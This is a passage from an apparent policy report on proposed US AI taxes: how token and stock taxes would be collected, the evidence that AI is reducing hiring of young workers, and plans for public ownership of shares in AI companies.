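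Irwin and colleagues aren't very concerned that companies would split text into fewer tokens to reduce their tax, because they expect more efficient splitting to save energy. But companies also change products purely to avoid tax. After Congress raised the tax on roll-your-own tobacco far above the tax on pipe tobacco in 2009, manufacturers relabelled much of their roll-your-own tobacco as pipe tobacco.

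A sentence in Burmese can take several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, so a flat tax per token would charge Burmese speakers more for the same help. One proposed solution is to set separate rates for different languages and families of models. The federal tax on spirits makes a similar adjustment by charging more for a gallon of stronger liquor, but there is no agreed measure of an AI model's strength. Sales taxes and VAT avoid the problem because they apply to the price.

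### Hidden reasoning

Customers often can't see all the reasoning they pay for, so they have to trust the lab's count of the tokens used. A tax inspector would have to trust it too. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to find ways of estimating the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer alone.

A percentage tax on the bill would cover reasoning tokens, because the bill already includes them. A unit tax could also use the bill. A lab that charges by the token has an incentive to report a high count to customers and a low one to the government, but the law could prevent it from doing both by requiring the same count on the invoice and the tax return. VAT relies on a similar conflict of interest. A business customer claims back the tax shown on its invoice, so the tax authority can compare that claim with what the seller reported.

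This check doesn't work for flat-rate subscriptions, since the customer's bill has no token count. Sales taxes and VAT don't require one, because they apply to a $20 subscription the same way whether the customer uses it once a month or all day.

### AI inside other software

Suppose a software company charges $20 a month for a word processor with an AI assistant, and buys $3 of tokens from a lab to run the assistant. A 35% tax would be $1.05 if it applied to the tokens and $7 if it applied to the whole subscription. If the law taxed only the part of the subscription that pays for AI, and the company valued that part at $1, the tax would be 35 cents.

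Bridgewater's tax would be simplest to collect when a software company buys tokens for its product, because that sale has its own invoice. Irwin and colleagues exempt business purchases, so their tax would have to apply to the customer's subscription, which would require an estimate of how much of the price was for AI. A company that runs its own model, as Google does, buys no tokens, so either tax would require that estimate.

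When a product combines taxed and untaxed parts, many US states tax the whole price unless the seller's records show a reasonable split. VAT authorities either divide the price or apply the main part's tax treatment to the whole product. Neither rule stops sellers from shifting charges to the untaxed part. The US federal tax on airline tickets, for example, doesn't apply to fees for checked bags, so airlines pay less tax when they lower the fare and charge separately for luggage. A software company could likewise raise the price of its word processor and include its AI assistant for "free".

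Free services funded by advertising have no price to tax, but some countries already tax the advertising revenue of large internet companies through digital services taxes. The United Kingdom's version, as introduced in 2020, took 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earned from British users. A tax on AI alone would still have to separate advertising revenue due to AI answers from revenue due to ordinary search results.

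### A lab's own use

When a lab uses its own model to write software, it doesn't pay anyone for the tokens. Casar's bill would cover this use if it counts all the tokens a model processes. The lab could value the tokens at the prices it charges the public, but it has no such price for a model it never sells.

An AI company using its own tokens is similar to a shop taking untaxed stock for its own use. Under state tax law, the shop owes "use tax", usually on what the stock cost. VAT has a comparable rule for goods that owners take for private use, but a business that produces a service for its own taxable work normally ends up owing nothing. Digital services taxes apply only to revenue, so they don't cover internal use.

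Oil companies often sell to their own affiliates, where the invoice price may be artificial, so Norway taxes those sales at an official "norm price." A commission could set an official price for tokens in the same way. This method would be more useful for pricing tokens than for dealing with missing token counts.

Another approach is to tax data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a tax on their operators' revenue, with a minimum tax on large users to discourage avoidance. The minimum tax could apply even to a lab that sells nothing to outsiders. But the Tax Foundation complained that Wyden's plan leaves key terms undefined, which would make it hard to administer.

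### Open-weight models run in-house

When a company runs an open-weight model on rented servers, the cloud company's bills provide a record of the computing it used. Irwin and colleagues admit that a company with its own machines is much harder to check. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that reports how its owner uses it. Both need more research, and neither would cover a small model on an ordinary laptop.

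Casar's bill would tax the company that runs a model, but only if the company uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That would spare hobbyists and many researchers, but it would also require the IRS to determine why a company uses AI. If a hospital uses a model to draft letters and, a year later, doesn't replace a secretary who retires, it could say that it adopted the model to send letters faster and that the saving was incidental.

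Most existing taxes don't apply to work a firm does for itself. A firm that does its own accounts pays no sales tax or VAT on its employees' bookkeeping, although it may pay tax on the computers they use. Digital services taxes don't apply either, because there is no revenue to tax. This gap is tolerable at a sales tax rate of 7%, but a 35% tax would give firms a much stronger reason to bring AI in-house.

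Electricity is easier to measure than tokens. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has introduced a bill to charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The charge would apply whether or not the AI was sold, but it would also cover data centres that do other work. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Bridgewater's estimate implies $150 billion a year if it is a total for 2027–2030. Raising that much would take a charge of about 85 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of electricity, even if data centres didn't cut their use.

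### Foreign suppliers

Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens in the country where the customer uses them, so a lab couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres abroad. VAT works much like this. A foreign company that sells online services to consumers in the European Union charges VAT at the rate set by the customer's country. Business customers usually report the tax themselves.

A 2018 U.S. Supreme Court ruling allows states to make sellers outside their borders collect sales tax. A federal precedent is the 4% tax on many premiums that Americans pay to foreign insurers. The U.S. payer generally sends in the tax, so the IRS doesn't have to pursue a company overseas. A token tax could work the same way when an American business buys AI from a foreign lab.

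Multinational companies could avoid the tax more easily. An American bank could have its Dublin subsidiary buy the tokens and send the results to staff in New York. Digital services taxes are designed to prevent this by basing liability on where the users are. The users' location is harder to determine when an AI agent works for several offices at once.

Those taxes have also caused trade disputes. The United States threatened tariffs on countries that kept them, because they fell mainly on American companies. An American token tax would probably provoke less retaliation if it treated domestic and foreign labs alike, since most of the money would come from American labs.

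The tax may be hardest to collect from individual customers. If a foreign chatbot company with no American office ignored the tax, the IRS would have to rely on the company's subscribers to pay it. Few Americans report the use tax they owe their states on untaxed online purchases, and few people who pay $10 a month for a chatbot would probably report a token tax either.

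## Is AI already displacing workers?

AI has not caused visible job losses across the US workforce. But companies have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best, and AI may well be part of the reason. This is a good reason to prepare for displacement, but a weaker reason to introduce a 35% tax now.

### Bridgewater's forecast

Bridgewater treats the issue as urgent but doesn't say in its public summaries how many jobs it expects AI to eliminate, or when. In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, written around June 2026, Jensen called job losses from AI one of the most plausible risks to the economy, although the firm's outlook for the year was calm.

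Jensen based that outlook partly on a Census Bureau survey, which found that fewer than 20% of US firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. Of those that had, more than 90% reported no effect on their number of employees over six months, and the others reported increases more often than cuts. Jensen also noted that companies were advertising more jobs for software engineers and people with AI skills.

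The survey could miss some displacement. A manager who doesn't replace a departing assistant may not see AI as the cause, and a company that closes because its rivals use AI doesn't answer the survey. Adoption is also rising. By December, a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

The best argument against waiting is that job losses may come suddenly. Jensen observed that companies have often needed a recession or a shock to their industry before using new technology to manage with fewer people. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. If AI follows that pattern, a wave of layoffs could come after several years of reassuring data.

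In mid-2026, Jensen thought a downturn was unlikely, partly because investment in AI was supporting the economy. By the same reasoning, a collapse in that investment could start a recession and give other companies a reason to replace staff with AI.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymised data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over, and compares employment in these groups since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Other researchers have combined exposure scores with employment records, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

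Between 2022 and June 2026, total employment in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

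The 19% is the gap in young workers' employment between exposed and less exposed jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. If programming and nursing would each have employed 100 young people, but 10 of the would-be programmers become nurses instead, programming employs 90 and nursing 110. That is a gap of 18%, even though everyone has work. Such switching could explain part of the 19% gap, but it did not make up for all the lost jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment grew in every older age group.

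Most of the change came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. If a company with 100 junior employees normally loses 30 a year and hires 30, cutting its hiring to 20 leaves it with 90 without any layoffs. This hurts people looking for a first job, and unemployment insurance usually doesn't cover them.

The best sign that AI is involved is that young workers' job growth varies with how people use AI in their occupation. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of additional leaning toward handing over tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline where people mainly used AI to help them work.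 Employees over 40 had slightly faster job growth in occupations with more of that kind of use.

### Other explanations for the gap

Comparisons like this can show that two groups of occupations diverged, but not what would have happened without AI. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, after many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. That year, US tax law also began requiring companies to spread their deductions for software development over several years. Either change could have reduced hiring in jobs exposed to AI around the time ChatGPT was released.

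Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the AI explanation for an earlier version of the Stanford results was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But they point out that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

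They also tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares young workers' job growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using companies with records since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Differences taken into account | Gap in job growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
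| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half, and what remains could be due to chance. The education result may mean that employers want fewer recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is especially good at what colleges teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so weak demand for graduates is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

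The sample is another reason for caution, because it contains too many large companies and only those that stayed in business throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap is smaller in national surveys. However, Census Bureau records broadly match the pattern by age and industry, and SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, cites other research that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. The gap is therefore probably real, but 19% may be too high for the country as a whole.

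### France and Canada

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in other occupations since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). The bank found no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without a discernible drop in headcount because new hires are a small part of a company's workforce. It is also harder to dismiss permanent staff in France than in the United States, so a company unsure how much work AI will take over has a reason to delay permanent hires or offer temporary contracts.

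The French result makes purely American explanations, such as the change in tax law, less convincing. It doesn't rule out rising interest rates as a cause, because the European Central Bank also began raising rates in 2022.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That suggests a generally weak job market, though AI could still have made it worse. If hiring fell by 20% in jobs with little exposure and 25% in exposed jobs (hypothetical figures), AI could explain at most a small part of the decline in exposed jobs.

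None of these studies found a broad fall in employment, so they don't support the idea that AI is already eroding the tax base. The threat to federal revenue that Wenger describes is still a forecast. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and they usually earn less than older colleagues.

### The economists' statement

Many economists want governments to prepare anyway. On 13 July 2026, three weeks before Bridgewater's paper, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Axios (2026) counted 16 Nobel laureates among them and reported two days later that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000. The statement said that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signatories thought it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they listed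 large-scale job displacement among the risks.

Brynjolfsson helped organise the statement, although his own study found no widespread displacement up to June 2026. The statement is consistent with that finding because it concerns what more powerful AI could do later. Anton Korinek, another organiser, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). Korinek had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March, and the signatories included senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

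The statement is good evidence that leading economists take the risk seriously, but it gives no estimate of how likely mass displacement is. It attracted such wide support partly because it was vague. The signatories called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without mentioning a token tax, so someone could sign the statement and still oppose Bridgewater's plan.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine's development, and blamed such steering for destroying nuclear power. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so governments need to redirect it. They disagree about whether governments can improve the direction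 of AI, a question that can't be settled with employment data.

### When to start a tax

Congress could tax AI now, pass a tax that rises automatically if displacement grows, or wait. Weinberg favours starting now and deciding later exactly how to spend the money. He argues that millions of people could need support even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, because the new jobs may come later and go to other people.

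If mass displacement never came, an early tax would have needlessly discouraged useful AI. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on taxable AI, sellers add the whole tax to their prices, and the elasticity of demand is 1. A 35% tax would collect about $52 billion but cost customers about $60 billion, counting both the higher prices and the lost benefits of AI they stop buying. The $8 billion difference would be waste, because nobody would receive it. A 10% tax would collect $18 billion and waste less than $1 billion. The lower rate would raise about a third as much money with about a ninth of the waste, and Congress could still increase it later. These estimates exclude any effect on investment or on hiring where AI helps workers.

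Casar's bill would raise its tax automatically once unemployment passed 5%. Anthropic favors waiting longer to introduce new taxes, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. The company proposes capital accounts and wage insurance now, with wage insurance topping up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. It would expand unemployment insurance if joblessness reached recession levels. Payments resembling a basic income, and new kinds of taxes to fund them, would come only with unprecedented unemployment. An AI tax would affect Anthropic directly, so the company has a financial interest in a late trigger.

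An unemployment trigger could easily miss the kind of displacement the Stanford data suggest. If young workers' employment in exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be about 12 more jobs for every 100 young workers employed in 2022. Because young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all workers. Many of those affected have probably found other work or returned to education, so the effect on unemployment would be smaller still. A trigger based on wages could also miss the displacement, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of it in base pay.

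Congress could instead tie the tax to the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. But adjusting for education halves that gap, so the tax rate could differ greatly depending on whether the formula makes that adjustment. AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake in that choice, which researchers can't settle.

Waiting avoids imposing a tax to address a problem that may never come, but it could leave the government unprepared. If Congress passed Casar's bill at the start of a recession, the tax would not begin for a year, so it would raise no revenue during the year when most automation-related job losses tend to occur.

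However, the government can help people before it collects a tax. In March 2020, Congress approved cash payments to most American households, funded by borrowing, and the first arrived in April. Preparing that kind of help is more urgent than collecting the money for it. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI doesn't justify failing to help workers today.

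The lack of better employment data is also no reason to put off other tax decisions. The Tax Policy Center argued in August, in an article also published by Brookings, that the debate over taxing AI misses an existing threat. Federal debt is one problem that doesn't depend on AI, since it grows faster than the economy in all four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examine.

Delay could matter more for Bridgewater's plan to buy shares. If AI companies become much more valuable, the same tax revenue will buy citizens a smaller stake, though waiting will have saved money if share prices fall.

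## Ways for the public to own part of AI companies

A government can buy shares in AI companies, as Bridgewater proposes, or require the companies to hand them over. If the token tax raised $600 billion and the government spent it all on shares, the public would own about 4% of the industry. A one-time tax paid in shares could give the public the same stake immediately. Bridgewater's method is easier to defend in court and gives the government less power over the companies, but the public could pay too much for its shares.

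### Four plans

The idea of collecting an AI tax in shares came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed that companies developing generative AI make a one-time tax payment in equity. Senator Bernie Sanders drew on their article for the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. OpenAI had suggested a national "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and President Trump spoke in June of a partnership between AI companies and the public. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) treats OpenAI's and Trump's ideas as one plan, because companies would donate shares to the fund OpenAI described.

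| Plan | Who pays | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | What citizens receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | Buyers and sellers of AI, through the token tax | Citizens | Not specified | Shares |
| Sanders | Existing shareholders, who give up half of each company | A public fund | The fund, which also gets board seats | Part of a yearly payout worth 5% of the fund |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Existing shareholders, who give up a smaller part | A public fund | The fund's board | A share of the profits, through the fund |
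| Trump and OpenAI | Shareholders of companies that volunteer | A national fund | Not settled | Possibly dividends |

The plans also differ in their effect on AI use. A token tax makes AI more expensive compared with employees, which is one of Bridgewater's aims, while a tax paid in shares does not change the price of AI. Congress could therefore use a token tax to equalise the treatment of people and machines, and a separate stock tax to give the public a stake in AI companies.

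### Sanders's 50% stock tax

Sanders's tax would give the public half of every large AI company, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has also called for the government to take half.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz explain that the companies would pay in newly issued shares. For the public to end up with half, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. No cash would change hands and the company would be worth the same as before, so each old share would lose half its value. An Anthropic share worth $120 would fall to $60.

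Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so a 5% payout would be $350 billion a year. קאהאן (2026), in *7 טריליון דולר על הכוונת*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, put the payment at about $1,000 a year for each citizen. With roughly 340 million people in the country, that would use up nearly the whole payout. Little would remain for housing and the other public needs that, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is also meant to fund.

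Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept regular sales in their essay on the bill, but in an earlier article they preferred a fund that keeps its shares and borrows against them, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*. Borrowing would preserve the public's votes, but the fund would still owe the money if its shares collapsed in value.

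Each company would pay the "one-time" tax only once, but the tax would stay in place for new companies, which would owe it when their AI sales reached $200 million. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the investor's stake in the tenth grows to $200 million, twice the total invested. If the tenth company then has to give up half its shares, the investor only breaks even. Windfall Trust adds that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, so investors could leave before that happens.

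### A smaller tax, and the lawsuits it would face

Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe a milder approach in their article, with "broad, but low-level, holdings" across the whole sector. They argue that AI's profits would probably still attract investment despite the tax, though they call any such prediction speculative. Their argument is more plausible for a 5% tax than for a 50% one. In the start-up example, a 5% stock tax would leave the investor with $190 million.

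A stock tax has some practical advantages over taxes paid in cash. A lab can pay it even if it is losing money or has little cash to spare. The tax can reach nonprofit owners and profits earned abroad, and the public gets its shares without waiting years for the company to report a taxable profit.

The tax would also be challenged in court immediately. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to argue that it is really a "taking" of private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. If the shareholders won, the government would owe them fair market value, which for Sanders's fund would be about $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year. Opponents could also call it a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

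The professors' best precedent is a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells to reseed oyster beds. Maryland took a tenth of the empty shells, a by-product of the oyster business. Sanders's tax would take half the ownership of a company, which is a much bigger step, so the case supports a small stock tax better than his. In 2025, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI settled a privacy lawsuit by giving the people it had harmed a 23% stake, but Clearview agreed to that, while a tax would be compulsory.

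Bridgewater's plan avoids the takings problem, because the government would pay willing sellers the market price.

### Voluntary donations

Sam Altman first pitched public shareholding to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). Trump said that sharing AI's success would make Americans "like it better". After Sanders announced his government equity bill, Altman met him and agreed in principle with some public ownership, though much less than half.

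Industry sources quoted by Nolan guessed that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June, so a donation of that size would have been worth between $8.5 billion and $43 billion, or about $25 to $125 per American. Donating before a stock-market listing would cost the company relatively little and earn it political goodwill. Anthropic, by contrast, was not discussing a donation with the administration at the time, according to a person close to the company.

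A voluntary plan raises no takings problem, although the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares. But the companies might want something in return. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this approach corruption, with companies paying Trump to delay regulation. They expect it to produce non-voting shares or privately negotiated contracts, which a later administration could undo. They offer no evidence of a specific bargain, but the suspicion is reasonable, since Nolan reports that Altman discussed the shares with officials during wider talks about AI regulation. A law that set the same percentage for every company would leave much less to negotiate.

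### What $600 billion would buy

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December the price had risen about 45% to roughly $120, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion. At that price, $600 billion would buy 28% of Anthropic.

The government couldn't buy that much on the stock exchange. Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company in its offering, and those shares were worth some $118 billion in early December. If the $600 billion is a four-year total, even one year's revenue of $150 billion would exceed that. Founders, employees and early investors held nearly all the rest of the company, and such holders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing.

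Spreading the money across the industry would make the purchases far easier. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the covered companies implies a total value of about $14 trillion in June. At that valuation, $600 billion would buy 4.3% of them, or about $1,750 in shares for each American if divided equally. If only a third of the revenue went to shares and the rest to payroll tax cuts and displaced workers, each person would get less than $600 worth.

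Purchases of this size have a precedent. The Bank of Japan bought funds that hold Japanese shares from 2010 until 2024 and ended up with roughly 7% of the country's stock market. That took more than a decade, whereas Bridgewater's plan would buy about 1% of the AI industry every year.

### How the purchases would affect prices

If Congress announced that the government would spend $150 billion a year on AI shares, traders would buy first, hoping to sell to the government at a higher price. Prices would jump before the government had bought anything.

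Economists disagree about the size of such jumps. In 1986, Andrei Shleifer found that shares rose by almost 3% when they joined the S&P 500 index, while index funds bought up to about 3% of them. That suggests that buying 1% of a company raises its share price by about 1%. The jump has since almost disappeared for companies joining the index, partly because traders are better prepared to sell to the funds. But Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated a much larger effect for the stock market as a whole, with each extra dollar invested adding about $5 to its value.

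The table shows what the two estimates would mean for $600 billion of purchases, assuming the government pays the higher price for every share.

| Purchase | Stake with no price rise | Stake if buying 1% raises prices by 1% | Stake if buying 1% raises prices by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| All companies covered by Sanders's bill | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

Buying across the whole industry would protect the public from most of the damage. The government could also buy small amounts on many days without announcing the dates, or hire several fund managers to trade separately.

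The token tax would lower share prices. A lab with $100 billion in sales and $80 billion in costs makes $20 billion in profit. If customers bear most of the tax and the lab keeps $93 of every $100 it used to charge, its profit would fall to $13 billion, even if it sold as much as before. Investors who value the company by its profit would cut its share price by 35%. On either estimate, that fall would be larger than the rise from the government's purchases, as long as those purchases covered the whole industry. The fall would be much smaller at a company like Microsoft, which earns most of its profit from other products.

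AI companies' share prices would probably fall once investors expected the tax, which might be years before the government started buying. The public would then buy its shares at a discount, because existing shareholders would already have taken the loss.

### Labs that don't trade on a stock exchange

Shares in an unlisted AI lab have no market price, and the government can buy them only if it finds a seller. The government could join a funding round, in which the company issues new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. It could also buy shares from employees and early investors, although private companies often reserve the right to block such sales.

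In either case, the government would have a weak negotiating position if the law required it to spend the tax revenue on AI shares, because sellers would know the government had to buy. Congress could cap the price at what private investors paid in the latest funding round, or let the government hold the money until the company went public.

The public could own part of an AI lab indirectly, by buying shares in a listed company that owns some or all of the lab. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025, but most of the money spent on Microsoft shares would go toward owning part of Windows, Office and its cloud business. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, so the public can only own part of DeepMind by also owning part of Google's search engine and YouTube.

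A stock tax can be collected without valuing the company, because the company owes a fixed percentage of its shares, such as 5%. The fund would not know the value of its holding until the company listed, but it wouldn't risk overpaying.

### Which companies count as AI companies

Sanders's bill defines AI companies as those involved in AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to PYMNTS. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI part, so that the public received a stake only in the AI part.

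That separation would be very hard at a company like Google, where the same data centres and models serve search, advertising and paid AI services. The parent company would also have a reason to shift profit out of the half-public AI business, for instance by charging it high rents for data centres. Windfall Trust points out that if a company put its AI assets into a separate holding company, the holding company would be hard to value if no other outsiders owned shares in it.

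Bridgewater has said only that the government would buy shares in "leading" AI companies. The choice of companies would matter to investors because the government would be a large and dependable buyer of the chosen companies' shares. Companies would therefore lobby to be included, whereas under Sanders's proposal they would lobby to be left out.

The list could also miss the companies that gain most from AI. Windfall Trust notes that the profits may go to the labs' suppliers, such as chip makers, or to businesses that use AI. If competition keeps prices low, consumers may get most of the benefit and no group of shareholders will do especially well. An index of the whole stock market would cover most of these possibilities, though it would give the public a smaller share of the gains if a few labs came to dominate.

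### Ownership without control

A large stake in an AI company can bring little control. At Anthropic, for example, a majority of the board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share they hold through a separate company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026).

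All other shareholders together therefore have 49.9% of the vote on those matters, so even someone who bought all their shares could not outvote the founders. If votes among these shareholders were proportional to their shares, a public stake of 28% would carry about 14% of the total vote. The founders' control ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow for amending it.

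Under Bridgewater's plan, that 14% would also be split among hundreds of millions of people. Individual investors in the United States typically vote only about a third of their shares. Citizens could appoint a common representative, but that person would have the concentrated power that Jensen wants to avoid. Bridgewater instead relies on regulators to control the labs, and they don't need to own shares to do so. Its proposals include supervising companies with more than 5% of compute.

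In a New York Times essay quoted by Ma, Sanders wrote that the bill would let the federal government block decisions that could harm Americans. The bill would guarantee the fund seats on company boards, but ordinary shares would not give it a veto at Anthropic, where half of them would carry about a quarter of the vote. Congress would have to override the company's voting rules to give the fund more votes.

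Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered having each company hand over the same percentage of every class of its shares, according to Windfall Trust. This approach is simple, but it would change control much more at some companies than at others. It is also unclear what it would mean at Anthropic, where the class that matters most consists of one share.

### Would buying shares subsidise the industry?

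Critics fear that the purchases would support the industry. How much they would do so depends partly on whether the government buys new or existing shares. A company that sells new shares receives the cash and can spend it on training models, while the money for existing shares goes to the shareholders who sell them and doesn't directly fund the company.

Existing shareholders would benefit in both cases if the share price rose. On the larger of the two estimates, $600 billion of purchases would raise the value of a $14 trillion industry by about 18%, or $2.5 trillion. A higher share price also lets a company issue fewer shares to raise the same amount of money or to give employees the same pay.

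Bridgewater responds that the tax on AI use would fund the purchases. If the labs bear a significant part of the tax, they will probably lose more from it than they gain from the government buying shares. The objection is more convincing if customers bear nearly all the tax, because a hospital, for example, would then pay more for AI and the money would go to people selling their AI shares.

The tax would also be unfair to smaller AI companies, because it would apply to their sales while the government used the proceeds to buy shares in their biggest competitors. A start-up's customers would help raise the share prices of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The government could reduce this unfairness by buying shares in each company in proportion to the tax its customers paid, although this would be impractical for very small companies.

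A stock tax gives the companies no money, so the criticism that it subsidizes them doesn't apply in the same way. Bearer-Friend and Polcz contrast it with the stakes in more than twenty companies that the Trump administration had bought with public money. But any public stake in the labs gives the government a financial reason to protect them. Windfall Trust warns that this could weaken other regulation and shield established labs from new competitors, especially if the government owned part of OpenAI but no part of its rivals.

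### David Sacks and nationalisation

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", opposes Sanders's bill as a step towards nationalisation, meaning government ownership or control of private companies. He joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public. Ma reports that his serious worry is a "central government AI" with power over information and behaviour. He thinks a government that owned the labs could use their models to rewrite history, watch its citizens and punish conservatives.

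Supporters reply that the bill would limit politicians' influence over the fund by having an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, modelled on the Federal Reserve, run it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that the government already has great power over AI companies without owning them. In June 2026, for example, the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think clear rules set by law would protect companies from sudden orders like this one.

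That reply is only partly convincing. A law on public ownership would not by itself repeal the powers the government used against Anthropic, so the government could end up with both. The commission's independence is also uncertain. The president would nominate its members from candidates Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to be bipartisan and independent too, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

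Sacks's warning applies much less to Bridgewater's plan. If citizens own the shares and can vote or sell them as they like, the government gains no seat on the board and no say over what a model tells its users. The government would need to hold the shares only between buying them and handing them out, and Congress could bar it from voting them during that time. A fund with non-voting shares would also address his concern about control, but it would give up the public influence that Sanders, Bearer-Friend and Polcz want.

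### Buying near a peak

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% in a day and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing, then rose to about $120 by 4 December. A government spending $1 billion on them would have received 12 million shares at $83, or 8.3 million at $120.

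Bridgewater's own leaders have warned about this risk. In September 2024, Jensen thought the AI bubble was still to come, according to a summary on Bridgewater's website. He wrote in *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase* that the companies' growing need for outside capital created "significant downside risks if anything went wrong". If the companies raise that capital by issuing new shares, the public's stake will also shrink. A citizen fund that owned 4% of a company would own 3.2% after the company increased its number of shares by a quarter.

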